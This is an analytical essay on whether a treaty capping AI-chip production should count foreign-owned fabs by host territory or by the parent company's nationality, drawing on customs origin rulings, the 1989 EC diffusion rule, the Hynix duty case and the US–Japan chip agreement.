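# Counting foreign-owned chip plants by host territory or by the parent company's nationality

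## The question and the five plants

A chip plant can stand in one country and belong to a company from another, so anyone counting its output by country has to choose between the two. In Phoenix, Arizona, the Taiwanese company TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes processors on silicon discs called wafers. Suppose states had agreed on an output cap, a yearly limit on the number of AI chips, or wafers of them, that their plants may make, and each state had a share of the total. If output counts toward the state where the plant stands, a wafer made in Phoenix uses up a little of the American share. If output counts toward the state of the parent company's nationality, the same wafer comes out of Taiwan's share, and the United States can still fill its own share from plants that American companies own.

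The territory rule counts a plant against the allowance of the state where it stands (the host state), while the parent rule counts it against the allowance of the parent company's state of nationality (the home state). The choice of rule changes what each government would want. Under the parent rule, a new TSMC plant in Arizona uses part of Taiwan's allowance and none of the United States', so Washington would try to attract foreign plants and Taipei might try to stop them. Under the territory rule, the plant uses part of the United States' allowance, and Taiwan's leading company can grow beyond what Taiwan's allowance permits.

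No state has agreed to such a cap. The closest published text is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty released in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would limit the computing power used to train AI models. To check compliance, inspectors would track chips from the factory onward, and large collections of chips would have to be kept at monitored sites. The draft has no rule for attributing a foreign-owned plant's output because it does not allot production among countries. A treaty that did would need such a rule before anyone could count each country's production.

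### From design to finished chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD design a chip by laying out billions of transistors, and the finished design is a file. Neither company owns a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, so they send the file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC dominates this business. It had 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung in second place, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by the Chinese-language news site 世界新聞網 in *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工*.

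In the front end, machines in the fab form the circuits on the wafer. They project patterns of light onto it, etch the patterns in, lay down thin films and add impurities to the silicon. Building up the layers takes several hundred steps over months, and it needs the most expensive equipment. In the back end, other plants cut the wafer into chips, package them and test them. AI chips are unusually hard to package because the processor has to sit right beside stacks of fast memory.

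Front end and back end often take place in different countries. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even chips from Arizona travel to Taiwan before they can be used, as Mint's *No more wafers* describes. The Phoenix wafer may therefore have an American designer, an American front end and a Taiwanese back end. A territory rule must specify which stage counts. The front end is the obvious choice, and the examples here use it.

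Fabs differ most in their node, a generation of chip-making process with a label such as 3nm or 2nm. The labels once referred to a length on the chip in nanometres. They are now closer to brand names, but a lower number still means more transistors in the same area and less power per calculation. Both gains matter a great deal for AI accelerators, the processors built to do the huge number of parallel multiplications AI models need. TSMC made Nvidia's V100 accelerator of 2017 on a 12nm process, the A100 of 2020 on 7nm, and the later H100 and Blackwell generations on processes of the 4nm class.

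### Arizona, Kumamoto, Dresden, Taylor and Leixlip

TSMC owns all of its Arizona operation, through a US subsidiary. The first fab there has been in volume production on N4, TSMC's 4nm process, since late 2024. The second fab's shell is finished, and TSMC is installing equipment for volume production in the second half of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). TrendForce's *Samsung Set to Benefit from TSMC's 'N-2' Rule* (2025) reports that this fab will run 3nm. TSMC plans 2nm production for the third. It broke ground on a fourth fab in March 2026 and a fifth on December 4.

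Sources disagree about how much TSMC has promised to invest in Arizona. At the December ceremony its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced "another 100 billion", and President Trump gave the new total as $365 billion. But TSMC had already announced that $100 billion in July, and AFP's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026) reports that the company told the agency its Arizona total is $265 billion. Reuters' *TSMC affirme n'avoir pas augmenté son investissement dans son usine de l'Arizona* reports that a White House official kept repeating the higher figure. The lower figure is better supported because it appears on TSMC's website and in a July release, the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The state expects ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre for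 that sum, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026).

TSMC operates in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, through a joint venture called Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM). DIGITIMES's *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)* (2026) describes it as majority-owned by TSMC. When the partners announced the second fab in February 2024, they planned for TSMC to hold about 86.5%, a Sony subsidiary 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. The first fab began mass production on older nodes in late 2024. Under a plan that Japan's economy ministry approved in October 2026, it will stop making 12–16nm chips and keep only its older 22–28nm lines, according to *熊本二廠 台積3奈米製程獲准* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

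The second Kumamoto fab, by contrast, is now planned for more advanced chips. TSMC first meant it for 6nm to 12nm chips, with some at 40nm, but has switched it to 3nm, which nobody has yet made in Japan. Production should start in December 2028. Both governments had a say in the change. Taiwan's economy ministry approved it in March 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026), and Tokyo cleared it for subsidy seven months later. The project could still be delayed or scaled back. TSMC says it will invest in phases as demand warrants, and only with Japanese government support, according to ANI's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*.

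Dresden has the most mixed ownership of the five. TSMC is to hold 70% of the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), and the German firms Bosch and Infineon and the Dutch firm NXP 10% each, according to dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026). The German government is paying €5 billion of the €10 billion cost. The builders celebrated the completed shell in September 2026. The project is on schedule and within budget, its president said in Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026). The fab will make 28/22nm and 16/12nm chips, mainly for cars. Schilling, in *Produktionsstart 2027*, expects the first chips at the end of 2027, which looks tight because the production equipment arrives only in the second half of that year.

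Samsung Electronics of South Korea owns the fab in Taylor, Texas, through its US subsidiary Samsung Austin Semiconductor. The fab will use a 2nm process, and its best-known customer is the carmaker Tesla. In July 2026 Samsung finished its version of Tesla's AI5 chip for self-driving systems, which it will make at Taylor, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*. Accounts of the plant's status conflict. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, put the start of production by September. Two months later, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) put the trial run in December and mass production in 2027. The later account is more believable because 世界新聞網 reported that Samsung was still installing machines in November. A second Taylor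 fab, also for 2nm, should follow in 2030, according to The News International's *Samsung targets second Texas plant to produce HBM base dies*.

Intel's campus at Leixlip, outside Dublin, reverses the usual pattern because the United States is the home state. Its newest plant, Fab 34, makes processors on the Intel 4 and Intel 3 nodes. In 2024, funds managed by Apollo, a New York investment firm, led an $11.2 billion purchase of 49% of the plant's joint venture, leaving Intel with 51%. Intel (2026) agreed in April 2026 to buy the stake back for $14.2 billion, and its first-quarter results (2026) list the purchase as complete, so Intel again owns all of Fab 34. Intel is also spending €5 billion on the campus, as The Irish Times' *Intel to invest €5bn in Leixlip campus on next-generation chips* (2026) reported in July. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server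 CPUs* (2026) reports that extra capacity for server processors on Intel 3 should arrive by the end of 2027.

Not all of these plants would matter to a cap on AI chips. Arizona plainly would, since Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix in October 2025. Taylor will matter once its 2nm lines run, but only if the treaty's definition of an AI chip includes processors for cars and robots. The second Kumamoto fab will have a suitable node from the end of 2028. Dresden could at most make something like Nvidia's 2017 accelerator, and the first Kumamoto fab could not make even that once it drops its 12–16nm lines.

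| Plant | Territory rule: counts toward | Parent rule: counts toward | Most advanced node | Advanced AI accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona | United States | Taiwan | 4nm; 3nm from 2027 | Yes, now |
| Kumamoto, first fab | Japan | Taiwan | 22nm under the new plan | No |
| Kumamoto, second fab | Japan | Taiwan | 3nm | From the end of 2028 |
| ESMC Dresden | Germany | Taiwan | 12nm | No |
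| Samsung Taylor | United States | South Korea | 2nm | From 2027 |
| Intel Leixlip | Ireland | United States | Intel 3 | Possible, but it makes general processors |

Leixlip is hard to classify. Intel 3 is advanced enough for an accelerator, but the plant makes Xeon and Core processors, general-purpose chips that AI data centres also buy in large numbers. Even Arizona's output depends mostly on what customers order. Apple's chief executive said at the December ceremony that the site would make more than 100 million chips in 2026 for Apple products, which are consumer devices. A cap on all wafers at advanced nodes would cover the phone chips and the Xeons, but a cap on finished accelerators would not. Samsung's second Taylor fab is also hard to classify, because its planned product for AMD and Nvidia is the base die of high-bandwidth memory, the bottom layer of the memory stacks that sit beside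 an accelerator.

### What gives a company its nationality

The territory rule requires only a plant's location, while the parent rule requires a test of the parent company's nationality. That test can be the state under whose law the company was incorporated, the state where it has its headquarters, the nationality of whoever controls it, or the nationality of its shareholders taken together. For most small firms, all four give the same answer.

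The country where a company operates, the country where it is incorporated and the nationality of its owners can all differ, as they did in the Barcelona Traction case, which the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, decided in 1970. Barcelona Traction supplied electricity in Catalonia, but its founders had incorporated it in Toronto in 1911, and by Belgium's account most of its shares belonged to Belgians. In 1948 a Spanish court declared it bankrupt. Belgium sued Spain over the shareholders' losses, and the International Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. The judges held that the right to take up a company's case belongs to the state under whose laws it was incorporated and on whose territory it has its registered office, which in this case was Canada. The company also had other ties to Canada, where for decades it had kept its accounts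 and share register and held board meetings.

The reasoning was partly practical. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and change hands often, so letting every shareholder's state bring a claim would cause confusion. The judgment concerns who may sue on a company's behalf and does not bind the drafters of a production treaty, who could choose any test. But scattered shares would create almost the same problem for a treaty under which chip production must be assigned to countries each year.

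TSMC's nationality depends on the test used. The company incorporated in Taiwan in 1987 and has its headquarters there, in Hsinchu, so it is Taiwanese by either of those measures. But investors outside Taiwan hold well over half of its stock, and the Taiwanese government's development fund holds only about 6%. A test based on shareholders would therefore make TSMC mostly foreign and stop counting much of the output of its fabs in Taiwan as Taiwanese. A test based on control barely works, because no single investor controls the company.

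However, if we apply the Court's incorporation test to the company that operates the plant, the parent rule gives the same answer as the territory rule in each of these cases. The company that runs the Phoenix fabs is an American corporation, ESMC is a German company, and JASM is a Japanese one. To give a different answer, a parent rule has to look through the local subsidiary to the company at the top of the chain and apply the incorporation or headquarters test there, as the table does.

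Joint ventures also complicate the parent count. A strict parent rule assigns all of Dresden's output to Taiwan because TSMC has the majority. An equity rule would divide it by ownership share, with 70% going to Taiwan, 20% to Germany and 10% to the Netherlands. Whether that seems fairer or harsher to the minority partners' governments depends on whether they have allowance to spare. The equity rule is also less stable, because stakes can be sold. Intel sold almost half of Fab 34 to Apollo in 2024 and bought it back in 2026. Both firms are American, so all the output would probably have been counted as American throughout, provided the counters went by Apollo's headquarters and not by the nationality of the investors in its funds. A sale to a Gulf or Japanese buyer would have moved 49% of the output to another country's account, even though the plant itself had not changed.

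Some in the industry would instead classify a plant by where engineers develop its process. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* quotes Naga Chandrasekaran, a senior Intel executive, distinguishing technologies "made in America" from those that are "truly American-made" on the basis of research and development. The distinction suits Intel, whose rivals in Arizona and Texas develop their processes in Taiwan and South Korea. It would also make Leixlip's output American. But unlike a test based on location, it accounts for the fact that a host state can gain a fab without gaining the ability to build the next one.

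### How far the two counts diverge

Industry statistics differ widely depending on whether they count by place or by company. Plants in the United States make about 10% of the world's chips, according to an estimate by the research firm IDC reported in Marketplace's *Semiconductor imports and exports have been rising all year* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States account for roughly half of world chip sales, according to a long-running count by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group.

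The gap between a tenth and a half overstates the difference between the territory rule and the parent rule, because sales figures count a chip by the nationality of the company whose name is on it. When TSMC makes an Nvidia processor in Taiwan, the sale counts as American, although both the plant and its owner are Taiwanese. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Marketplace that most of the profit on a chip often goes to the design firm. That could be an argument for a third rule, which would count chips by the designer's country and so count most of the world's AI accelerators as American.

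A better comparison counts the same goods by both methods. In October 2026 the SIA did this for the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy, worth about $27 billion a year. Companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95% of those inputs, but factories in those regions make only 68%, according to *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). The gap of 27 percentage points is worth about $7 billion a year. The United States makes only 21% of the total, according to *삼성·SK 美공장 건설비 부담 커질라…美 반도체업계 "관세 낮춰라" 요구* (서), which reports on the same study.

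The figures differ because some companies make equipment outside their home countries. Xataka's *EEUU depende de China para fabricar chips más de lo que reconoce* points out that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, also builds them in Singapore and Taiwan, and that KLA, another American company, has production in Singapore and China. China's share of the supply is about 1% by headquarters and 5% by place of production. The SIA, a trade group, had a motive to publish because it wants lower tariffs on imported inputs, and a high figure for foreign production helps its case. But both percentages describe the same purchases, and the SIA's motives don't explain a gap that size.

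## Customs origin: a chip comes from where its wafer was made

Customs officers have to name a country of origin for every imported chip because the duty depends on it. American importers have paid 50% on Chinese chips since January 2025, and a second duty on the same goods, now set at zero, is due to rise in June 2027, according to Mondaq's *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?*. Neither duty applies to a chip that counts as Japanese or Taiwanese. Officials have therefore ruled many times on which country a chip comes from when several helped to make it, and a production cap would raise a similar question.

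No treaty sets out how customs officials should decide where a chip comes from. Governments began negotiating common rules of origin at the World Customs Organization in Brussels in 1995, but the delegates gave up after about eight years and 21 sessions. In *Substantial Transformation*, the New York customs lawyer John Peterson explains that most countries wanted their own method to become the global standard. Under the four methods he counts, officials can assign origin to the country where work produced a commercially different article, where work moved the goods to another heading of the tariff schedule, where a minimum share of the value arose, or where a specified manufacturing step took place.

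To decide a chip's origin, the United States looks at where it became a different article, China looks at where its tariff heading changed, and the European Community named a specific production step. All three rules place the origin at the fab. Their agreement is better evidence that the fab's location is a sensible basis for counting than any one rule would be alone.

### The American test

Under US law, a product originates in the last country where it underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning that it became a new article with a new name, character or use. The wording goes back to a 1908 Supreme Court decision. In a 1940 case that Peterson describes, an importer brought in wooden blocks marked "Japan", drilled holes in them and set bristles in the holes to make hairbrushes and toothbrushes. The court held that the brushes were new articles, so the law did not require the maker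 to tell buyers where the wood came from.

In principle a change in name, character or use is enough by itself, though courts give a change of name alone little weight. They decide case by case, and the results can be hard to reconcile. Courts have ruled that putting filler sheets into a binder to make a photo album is a substantial transformation, but that drawing rigid steel rod into flexible wire is not.

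A chip's customs origin is the country where it was last transformed into something new. A blank silicon wafer plainly becomes something new in the fab. If packaging then turns it into something new again, the chip's origin is the packaging country, no matter how much harder the fab's work was. The fab's country can be the origin only if packaging is not a transformation.

### How origin moved from the packaging plant to the fab

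In 1980 US customs ruled that chips originated in the country where they were assembled, because their dies, the small rectangles of silicon that each carry one circuit, had no functional use before assembly. In that case, C.S.D. 80-227, workers attached the dies, wired them, sealed them in a casing, and tested and marked the result. The decision does not mention the earlier work in the fab. Customs cited it in at least ten rulings between 1990 and 2007, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024).

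A May 2020 ruling, H309802, had the opposite result. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of origin of transistors* (2020) concerned power transistors imported by the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. They began as blank wafers in the United States, went through the front end in Italy and were packaged at a plant in China. The company had been declaring them as Chinese, which had become expensive. Since 2018 the United States had charged extra duties on Chinese goods under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices. STMicroelectronics asked customs to agree that the transistors were Italian.

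Much of its evidence was about time and skill. The Italian stage took 11 weeks, or 95% of the processing time, while the Chinese stage took about four days and accounted for 12% of the value. Customs relied on function instead. The transistors already worked when they left Italy, and tests before and after packaging gave the same electrical results. Some customers bought similar transistors unpackaged. Customs compared the case with one about stereo systems, in which a court had held that working Chinese components did not become Mexican when a factory in Mexico put them into cabinets.

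In September 2024 customs applied the same reasoning to ordinary silicon circuits with a more complicated mix of nationalities. Ruling H341544 concerned 3PEAK, which designs analog chips for cars, medical equipment and other products. Its engineers in China turn a circuit design into a file, which contract foundries in Japan or Taiwan use to carry out the whole front end. A finished wafer from Japan carries 12,000 dies, and one from Taiwan carries 36,000. Contractors in China then thin the wafers, saw them into dies, fix each die to a metal frame, attach gold wires, seal the assembly in epoxy and test it.

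The chip's design, packaging and final testing are all Chinese, but U.S. Customs and Border Protection held that the chip is Japanese or Taiwanese, depending on where the foundry is. Every die left the fab with its full circuit function and its use already settled, and the work in China amounted to minor processing. The section 301 duty on Chinese goods therefore did not apply.

The ruling gave no weight to the design work in China or to ownership. It does not name the foundries, let alone their shareholders. It would be the same if a Chinese company owned the fab in Taiwan or a Taiwanese company owned the fab in Japan.

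Customs explains this as a change in technology, not in law. It says origin has always gone to the country where the circuit becomes functional, which happened during assembly in 1980 and happens in the fab with newer chips. The principle has stayed the same, but technology seems a weak explanation for the different result. A die made in 1980 also carried a complete circuit before packaging, and a die made today still does nothing in a computer until someone connects it to external circuitry. In 1989, when chips were much closer to those of 1980 than to today's, the European Commission decided that the fab supplies all of a chip's functions.

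A more likely reason is that importers began to ask. The older rulings contain very little about the front end. Once Chinese origin carried a heavy duty, companies that packaged chips in China had a strong reason to describe their fabs' work in detail.

### AMD's processors

The American ruling closest to the case of the Phoenix wafer dates from May 2025. AMD, which owns no fabs, asked about its Ryzen processors for personal computers and its EPYC processors for servers. Fabs in the United States or Taiwan make the dies, and plants in China, Malaysia or Taiwan package them, depending on which has capacity. U.S. Customs and Border Protection decided in *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025), its ruling N347497, that the finished processor is American or Taiwanese, depending on where the fab is. Packaging in China does not expose it to the section 301 duty.

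The owner of the American fab is again irrelevant. On this reasoning, a processor that TSMC makes in Arizona and packages in Taiwan is an American product.

Rulings later that year applied the same reasoning. In *The country of origin of integrated circuits* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection found a controller chip for LED backlights to be South Korean because its front-end manufacturing took place in South Korea, although a Chinese plant packaged it. In *The country of origin of micro controller integrated circuits* (2025), the agency found a microcontroller for solar panels to be Singaporean. A fab in Singapore made the circuits, a Japanese site tested the wafers, a Chinese plant packaged the chips and a Korean plant loaded their software.

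The software step is more debatable than the ruling makes it look. Peterson points to a 1982 case in which a court treated programming a memory chip as a real change of character.

### A possible exception, and a common mistake

A September 2025 ruling fits this pattern badly. Analog Devices, an American chipmaker, asked for the origin of a converter that turns voltages into digital readings. A fab in Singapore did nearly all of the fabrication, including lithography, etching, ion implantation, diffusion and metal wiring. A plant in Taiwan then added a last layer of copper wiring and the solder balls that connect the chip to a circuit board, and a plant in the Philippines tested the wafers and sawed them up. In ruling N352561, *The country of origin of an integrated circuit* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection decided that the chip's country of origin was Taiwan.

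Customs reasoned that the wafers left Singapore without some essential circuitry, which the work in Taiwan completed. It could therefore count that work as part of the front end and keep its principle intact. 3PEAK's contractors in China also put copper bumps on the wafers, but customs treated that step as minor. According to what 3PEAK told customs, its dies already had complete circuits, unlike the wafers from Singapore. The ruling can depend heavily on how the applicant describes the last layer of metal.

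That is one reason not to rely too heavily on any single ruling. Each applies only to the facts in the request and rests on the assumption that they are accurate and complete. If the importer changes the process, it has to request a new ruling. The Analog Devices and AMD rulings also came from the agency's New York office, and headquarters can revoke that office's decisions.

Still, the general direction is clear enough to correct a common claim in the press. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China's new semiconductor rule spares Taiwan fabs* contrasted Chinese and American practice and said US customs would treat a memory chip made in Japan and packaged in China as Chinese. That would follow from the 1980 decision, but customs had chosen Japan in an almost identical case, the 3PEAK ruling, seven months before the article.

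### Packages with dies from several countries

AMD's processors contain one kind of die that holds the processor cores and another that handles memory and outside connections. Under the AMD ruling, a package's origin is clear if its dies all come from American fabs or all come from Taiwanese fabs, but not if its cores come from Arizona and its connection die from Taiwan.

One way Customs could determine a Ryzen's origin is by the origin of its most important die, presumably the one with the cores. In another ruling of September 2024, on a diode, the agency looked for the dominant component that gives the product its character. Peterson objects to this practice on principle, because the legal test is whether a new article has emerged, and in Peterson's view the origin of one "essential" part does not settle that.

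Customs could also decide that combining the dies makes a new article, which would make the country of the packaging plant the origin. It did so in May 2026 for a large power switch from Dynex Semiconductor, a British firm that a Chinese maker of railway equipment took over in 2008. Workers in Britain assemble the switch from 36 Chinese dies, a Chinese circuit board, and a ceramic and baseplate from Japan. Customs held in ruling N360870, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of a IGBT module* (2026), that the dies lose their separate identities in the assembled switch, making it a product of the United Kingdom. An AI accelerator, which has logic dies and several stacks of Korean memory side by side in one package, falls somewhere between the Ryzen and the British switch, and nobody can say with confidence which of these customs would treat it like.

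The remaining possibility is to give up on a single origin and count each die where a fab made it. The answers come out quite differently:

| Package | Most important die | Place of assembly | Each die separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores from Arizona, connection die from Taiwan, packaged in Malaysia | United States | Malaysia | United States and Taiwan |
| AI logic from Arizona, memory from South Korea, packaged in Taiwan | United States | Taiwan | United States and South Korea |
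| AI logic from Taiwan, memory from South Korea, packaged in Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan and South Korea |

Even the memory may not have one origin for long, since Samsung plans to make base dies for memory stacks in Texas.

Counting each die separately looks best for a cap. Following the most important die would leave the memory uncounted, and following the assembly would credit Taiwan with a large share of America's output for as long as TSMC does its advanced packaging in Taiwan. Customs officers cannot easily split a package, because each item needs a single duty rate. Treaty inspectors could avoid this problem by counting wafers, since nearly every wafer gets its circuits in a single fab.

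### Europe names a step

The European Community, forerunner of the European Union, put in writing that a chip's origin was where its wafer was made three decades before the United States did. Its general rule assigned a product's origin to the country where the last substantial, economically justified operation took place. For chips, that had meant assembly. According to the Oireachtas record *EC Origin Rules for Local Content*, the Irish government told parliament in October 1988 that the European Commission wanted to move the test to an earlier stage.

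The European Commission changed the rule in February 1989. *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 288/89* gives a chip the origin of the country where diffusion took place. Engineers use "diffusion" for one way of adding impurities to silicon. The regulation defines it as the process that forms circuits on a semiconductor base by selectively introducing a suitable impurity, and trade lawyers came to use it as shorthand for the whole front end of chipmaking.

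The Commission argued that diffusion is technically very sophisticated, requires great precision and heavy investment in research, and gives the circuit all its functions. It considered assembly and testing so much less important that even together they could not count as a substantial operation. US customs would later adopt the second half of that argument, but the European regulation leaves much less room for dispute. The Analog Devices converter underwent diffusion in Singapore, so under the European wording it would be Singaporean, whatever a plant in Taiwan added afterwards.

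The Los Angeles Times article *EC Restricts Microchip Marketing* reported that diplomats expected the rule to sharpen American and Japanese charges of protectionism. Several big American and Japanese firms made wafers at home and only assembled chips in Europe, and those chips would no longer count as European. Of the Japanese firms, Fujitsu assembled chips in Ireland, and Toshiba and Hitachi did so in West Germany, according to the trade news service Tech Monitor. The European firms Philips, Siemens and Plessey already had fabs in the Community.

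But Motorola and NEC did too, both in Scotland, and their chips passed. The rule favoured plants in Europe over plants elsewhere, regardless of the owner's nationality.

Losing European origin could have consequences beyond the duty on the chip. The Commission was also proposing to require 45% local content for video recorders and photocopiers to count as European, and using chips from Japanese wafers would make that threshold harder to reach. This gave chipmakers' customers a reason to press for local fabs.

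It is harder to establish whether the rule drew fabs to Europe. Tech Monitor reported that the Japanese companies were expected to see no alternative to building front ends there. Fujitsu announced a fab in north-east England in 1989 and Intel chose Leixlip the same year, so the timing fits. However, the Community was about to complete its single market, which gave foreign firms a separate reason to set up inside it, and Ireland offered grants and low tax on manufacturing profits. Intel also already had a share in some European fabrication through a joint venture in France. The rule probably influenced the Japanese firms that only assembled in Europe, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that it influenced Intel.

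### The duty on Korean memory, and the fab in Oregon

In 2003 the United States had to apply the idea to a company with fabs in two countries. Micron, the American memory maker, had complained that the South Korean government was subsidising Micron's rivals. That June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Final Affirmative Countervailing Duty Determination* (2003) set a countervailing duty, an import duty meant to cancel out a foreign subsidy. The rate for Hynix, now SK Hynix, was 44.71%. Samsung's measured subsidy was 0.04%, too small to count, so it paid no countervailing duty.

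Commerce calculated a separate duty rate for each company, since one had received the money and the other had not, but it defined the goods covered by territory. The duty applied to memory chips made from wafers processed in South Korea, wherever the chips were packaged, and excluded chips from wafers made elsewhere, even if they were packaged in South Korea.

Hynix owned a fab in Eugene, Oregon. Chips made there and sold inside the United States were not imports, so no import duty could have applied to them. If Hynix had sent an Oregon wafer to Korea for packaging and then brought the chips back, they would have arrived as a Korean company's product from a Korean plant. Hynix would still have owed no duty on them, because the wafer was made in Oregon.

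The duty on Korean chips did not cover a Korean-owned fab on American soil, which is striking because the subsidies had gone to the company. The disputed items included loans, forgiven debt and a swap of debt for shares during Hynix's rescue in 2001. Money that keeps a company alive presumably helps all its fabs, so this duty had an especially good reason to follow the owner. The same document describes the Virginia operation of Infineon, a German company, as a domestic producer.

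The decision also gives a partial precedent for mixed packages. Commerce charged the duty on memory modules, the small circuit boards that hold several memory chips, if they contained Korean chips. It exempted modules whose other parts changed their function to something other than memory, such as graphics cards. AI accelerators are descended from graphics cards, so a cap that copied this wording could miss the Korean memory in every accelerator.

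By 2006 Hynix's duty rate had fallen to 4.91%, and the U.S. Department of Commerce revoked the duty order effective August 2008 (*Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors from the Republic of Korea*, 2009).

### China's notice of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, during a tariff war in which Chinese duties on American goods had reached 125%, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association sent its members an urgent notice. The association said importers should declare the location of the wafer fab as a chip's origin, whether or not the chip has been packaged (Baptista and Pan, 2025, *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs*).

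Chinese regulations, like American ones, assign origin by the last substantial transformation, but their main test is whether the goods moved to a new four-digit heading of the tariff schedule. A blank wafer prepared for electronics falls under heading 3818, and an integrated circuit under 8542. The move from 3818 to 8542 happens in the fab. Packaging leaves the chip in 8542, so it doesn't change the chip's origin.

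Some reports described the notice as a new rule. An unnamed source at the association denied this, and an analyst at the research firm Sigmaintell agreed that the customs standard had not changed, according to *The "Place of Tape-Out as Origin" Rule for Semiconductors Clarified Again!* (2025). In practice, however, importers had declared chips by place of design, fabrication or packaging, more or less as they chose, and nobody had much reason to object while duties were low.

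The notice divided American companies by where their wafers are made. Texas Instruments was the most exposed to tariffs, and Intel, Micron and ON Semiconductor were also exposed because they have fabs in the United States. AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm avoided tariffs on the chips that TSMC makes for them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware correctly put Intel in both groups, because Intel also buys wafers from Taiwan. The rule can therefore tax some of a company's chips and not others.

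It also worked against the Arizona project. An Nvidia chip from Phoenix faced China's 125% duty on entry, but the same chip from Hsinchu did not. Wency Chen of the *South China Morning Post* noted that the clarification could undermine President Trump's plan to bring manufacturing back to America, and might help Chinese foundries. Investors seem to have agreed about the foundries, as shares in one of them, Hua Hong, rose by more than 19% that day. Washington and Beijing cut most of the new duties a month later, so the rule had little time to move any production.

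Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and *China's tariff on chips is not as widespread as you might think* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, refers to chips from "the country's Taiwan region". Yet China's customs regulations assign origin to a "country (region)", which allows Taiwan its own origin without treating it as a state. A production treaty would need similar wording before China could accept a separate Taiwanese share.

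Neither country appears to have stopped using the fab's location to determine a chip's origin in 2026. Lexis China's *GAC Seeks Comments on Amending the Regulations* (2026) summarises a draft amendment to China's general origin regulations, which the country's customs administration published in April. Officials currently disregard minor processing only when they decide whether goods come wholly from one country. Under the draft, they would disregard it in every origin decision. If they regard packaging as minor, the change would slightly strengthen the case for assigning origin to the place where the wafer was made.

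The United States has kept the same origin test, but more duties now depend on it. DLA Piper's *Customs compliance risks amid evolving U.S. trade measures and China customs enforcement* (2026) describes an extra duty of 10% or 12.5% that Washington has charged since July 2026 on most goods from 60 economies, according to their origin. A presidential order of June 2026 also requires customs to collect more information about who owns importing companies, but that ownership does not affect the origin of the goods. The American chip tariffs of 2026 take some account of who builds the fabs through allowances on the duty, not through the origin test.

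### Borrowing the rule for a cap

Customs origin is used to charge the right duty on goods at a border and to tell buyers where a product was made. It does not measure how much a country produces. A chip that TSMC makes in Phoenix, packages in Arizona and sells in Texas never crosses a national border, so customs never records it. As packaging plants open in Arizona, more American output will be missing from customs data. An output cap would have to count those chips too.

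Importers today want their chips to come from a country with a low duty, and customs watches for attempts to manipulate origin. Chinese officials have reportedly been examining whether a Japanese plastic gains a new origin when it is lightly blended in South-East Asia, before it enters China under a claim to preferential duty. In 2026 they also penalised importers who had used false certificates, DLA Piper reports. A cap would change the incentive, because companies would want their chips to come from a country with unused allowance. The Analog Devices ruling suggests one way to arrange that. A fab in a country that had run out of allowance could leave off the last layer of wiring and send the wafers to a plant in a country with allowance left. Under a tariff, such a manoeuvre loses some revenue, but under a cap it would mean that AI chips count against a country that lacks the fabs to make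 them.

American courts have warned against carrying the test from one law to another. In an orange juice case that Peterson cites, a court held that officials cannot apply the criteria in the same way under every statute. A chip can therefore be American for one purpose and not for another, even within one government. In the AMD ruling, for example, Customs was willing to treat a processor from an American fab as a US product, but it left it to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, to decide whether AMD may print "Made in the USA" on the box.

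A treaty could borrow from customs law the rule that a chip originates at the fab, preferably in the European form, which names the manufacturing step that decides origin rather than relying on where the last function appears. Inspectors would then have to count wafers inside the fab, when the transistors are formed and before anyone packages, ships or sells them.

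## The US–Japan chip agreement: counting by the company's nationality

Under their chip agreement of 1986 to 1996, the United States and Japan measured how open Japan's market was by foreign companies' share of chip sales there. A company could count as foreign even if its fab was in Japan. Customs officers, by contrast, go by where a chip's fab is, regardless of who owns the fab.

The agreement followed a slump in 1985, when the market for memory chips collapsed, Japanese firms sold below cost, and most American firms stopped making DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. That June the SIA filed a complaint under section 301, the same law Washington later used against Chinese chips. The SIA had no document proving that Japan kept foreign firms out, so it relied on market shares. In 1984, American producers had over 83% of sales in the United States and 55% in Europe, but only 11%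 in Japan, according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996).

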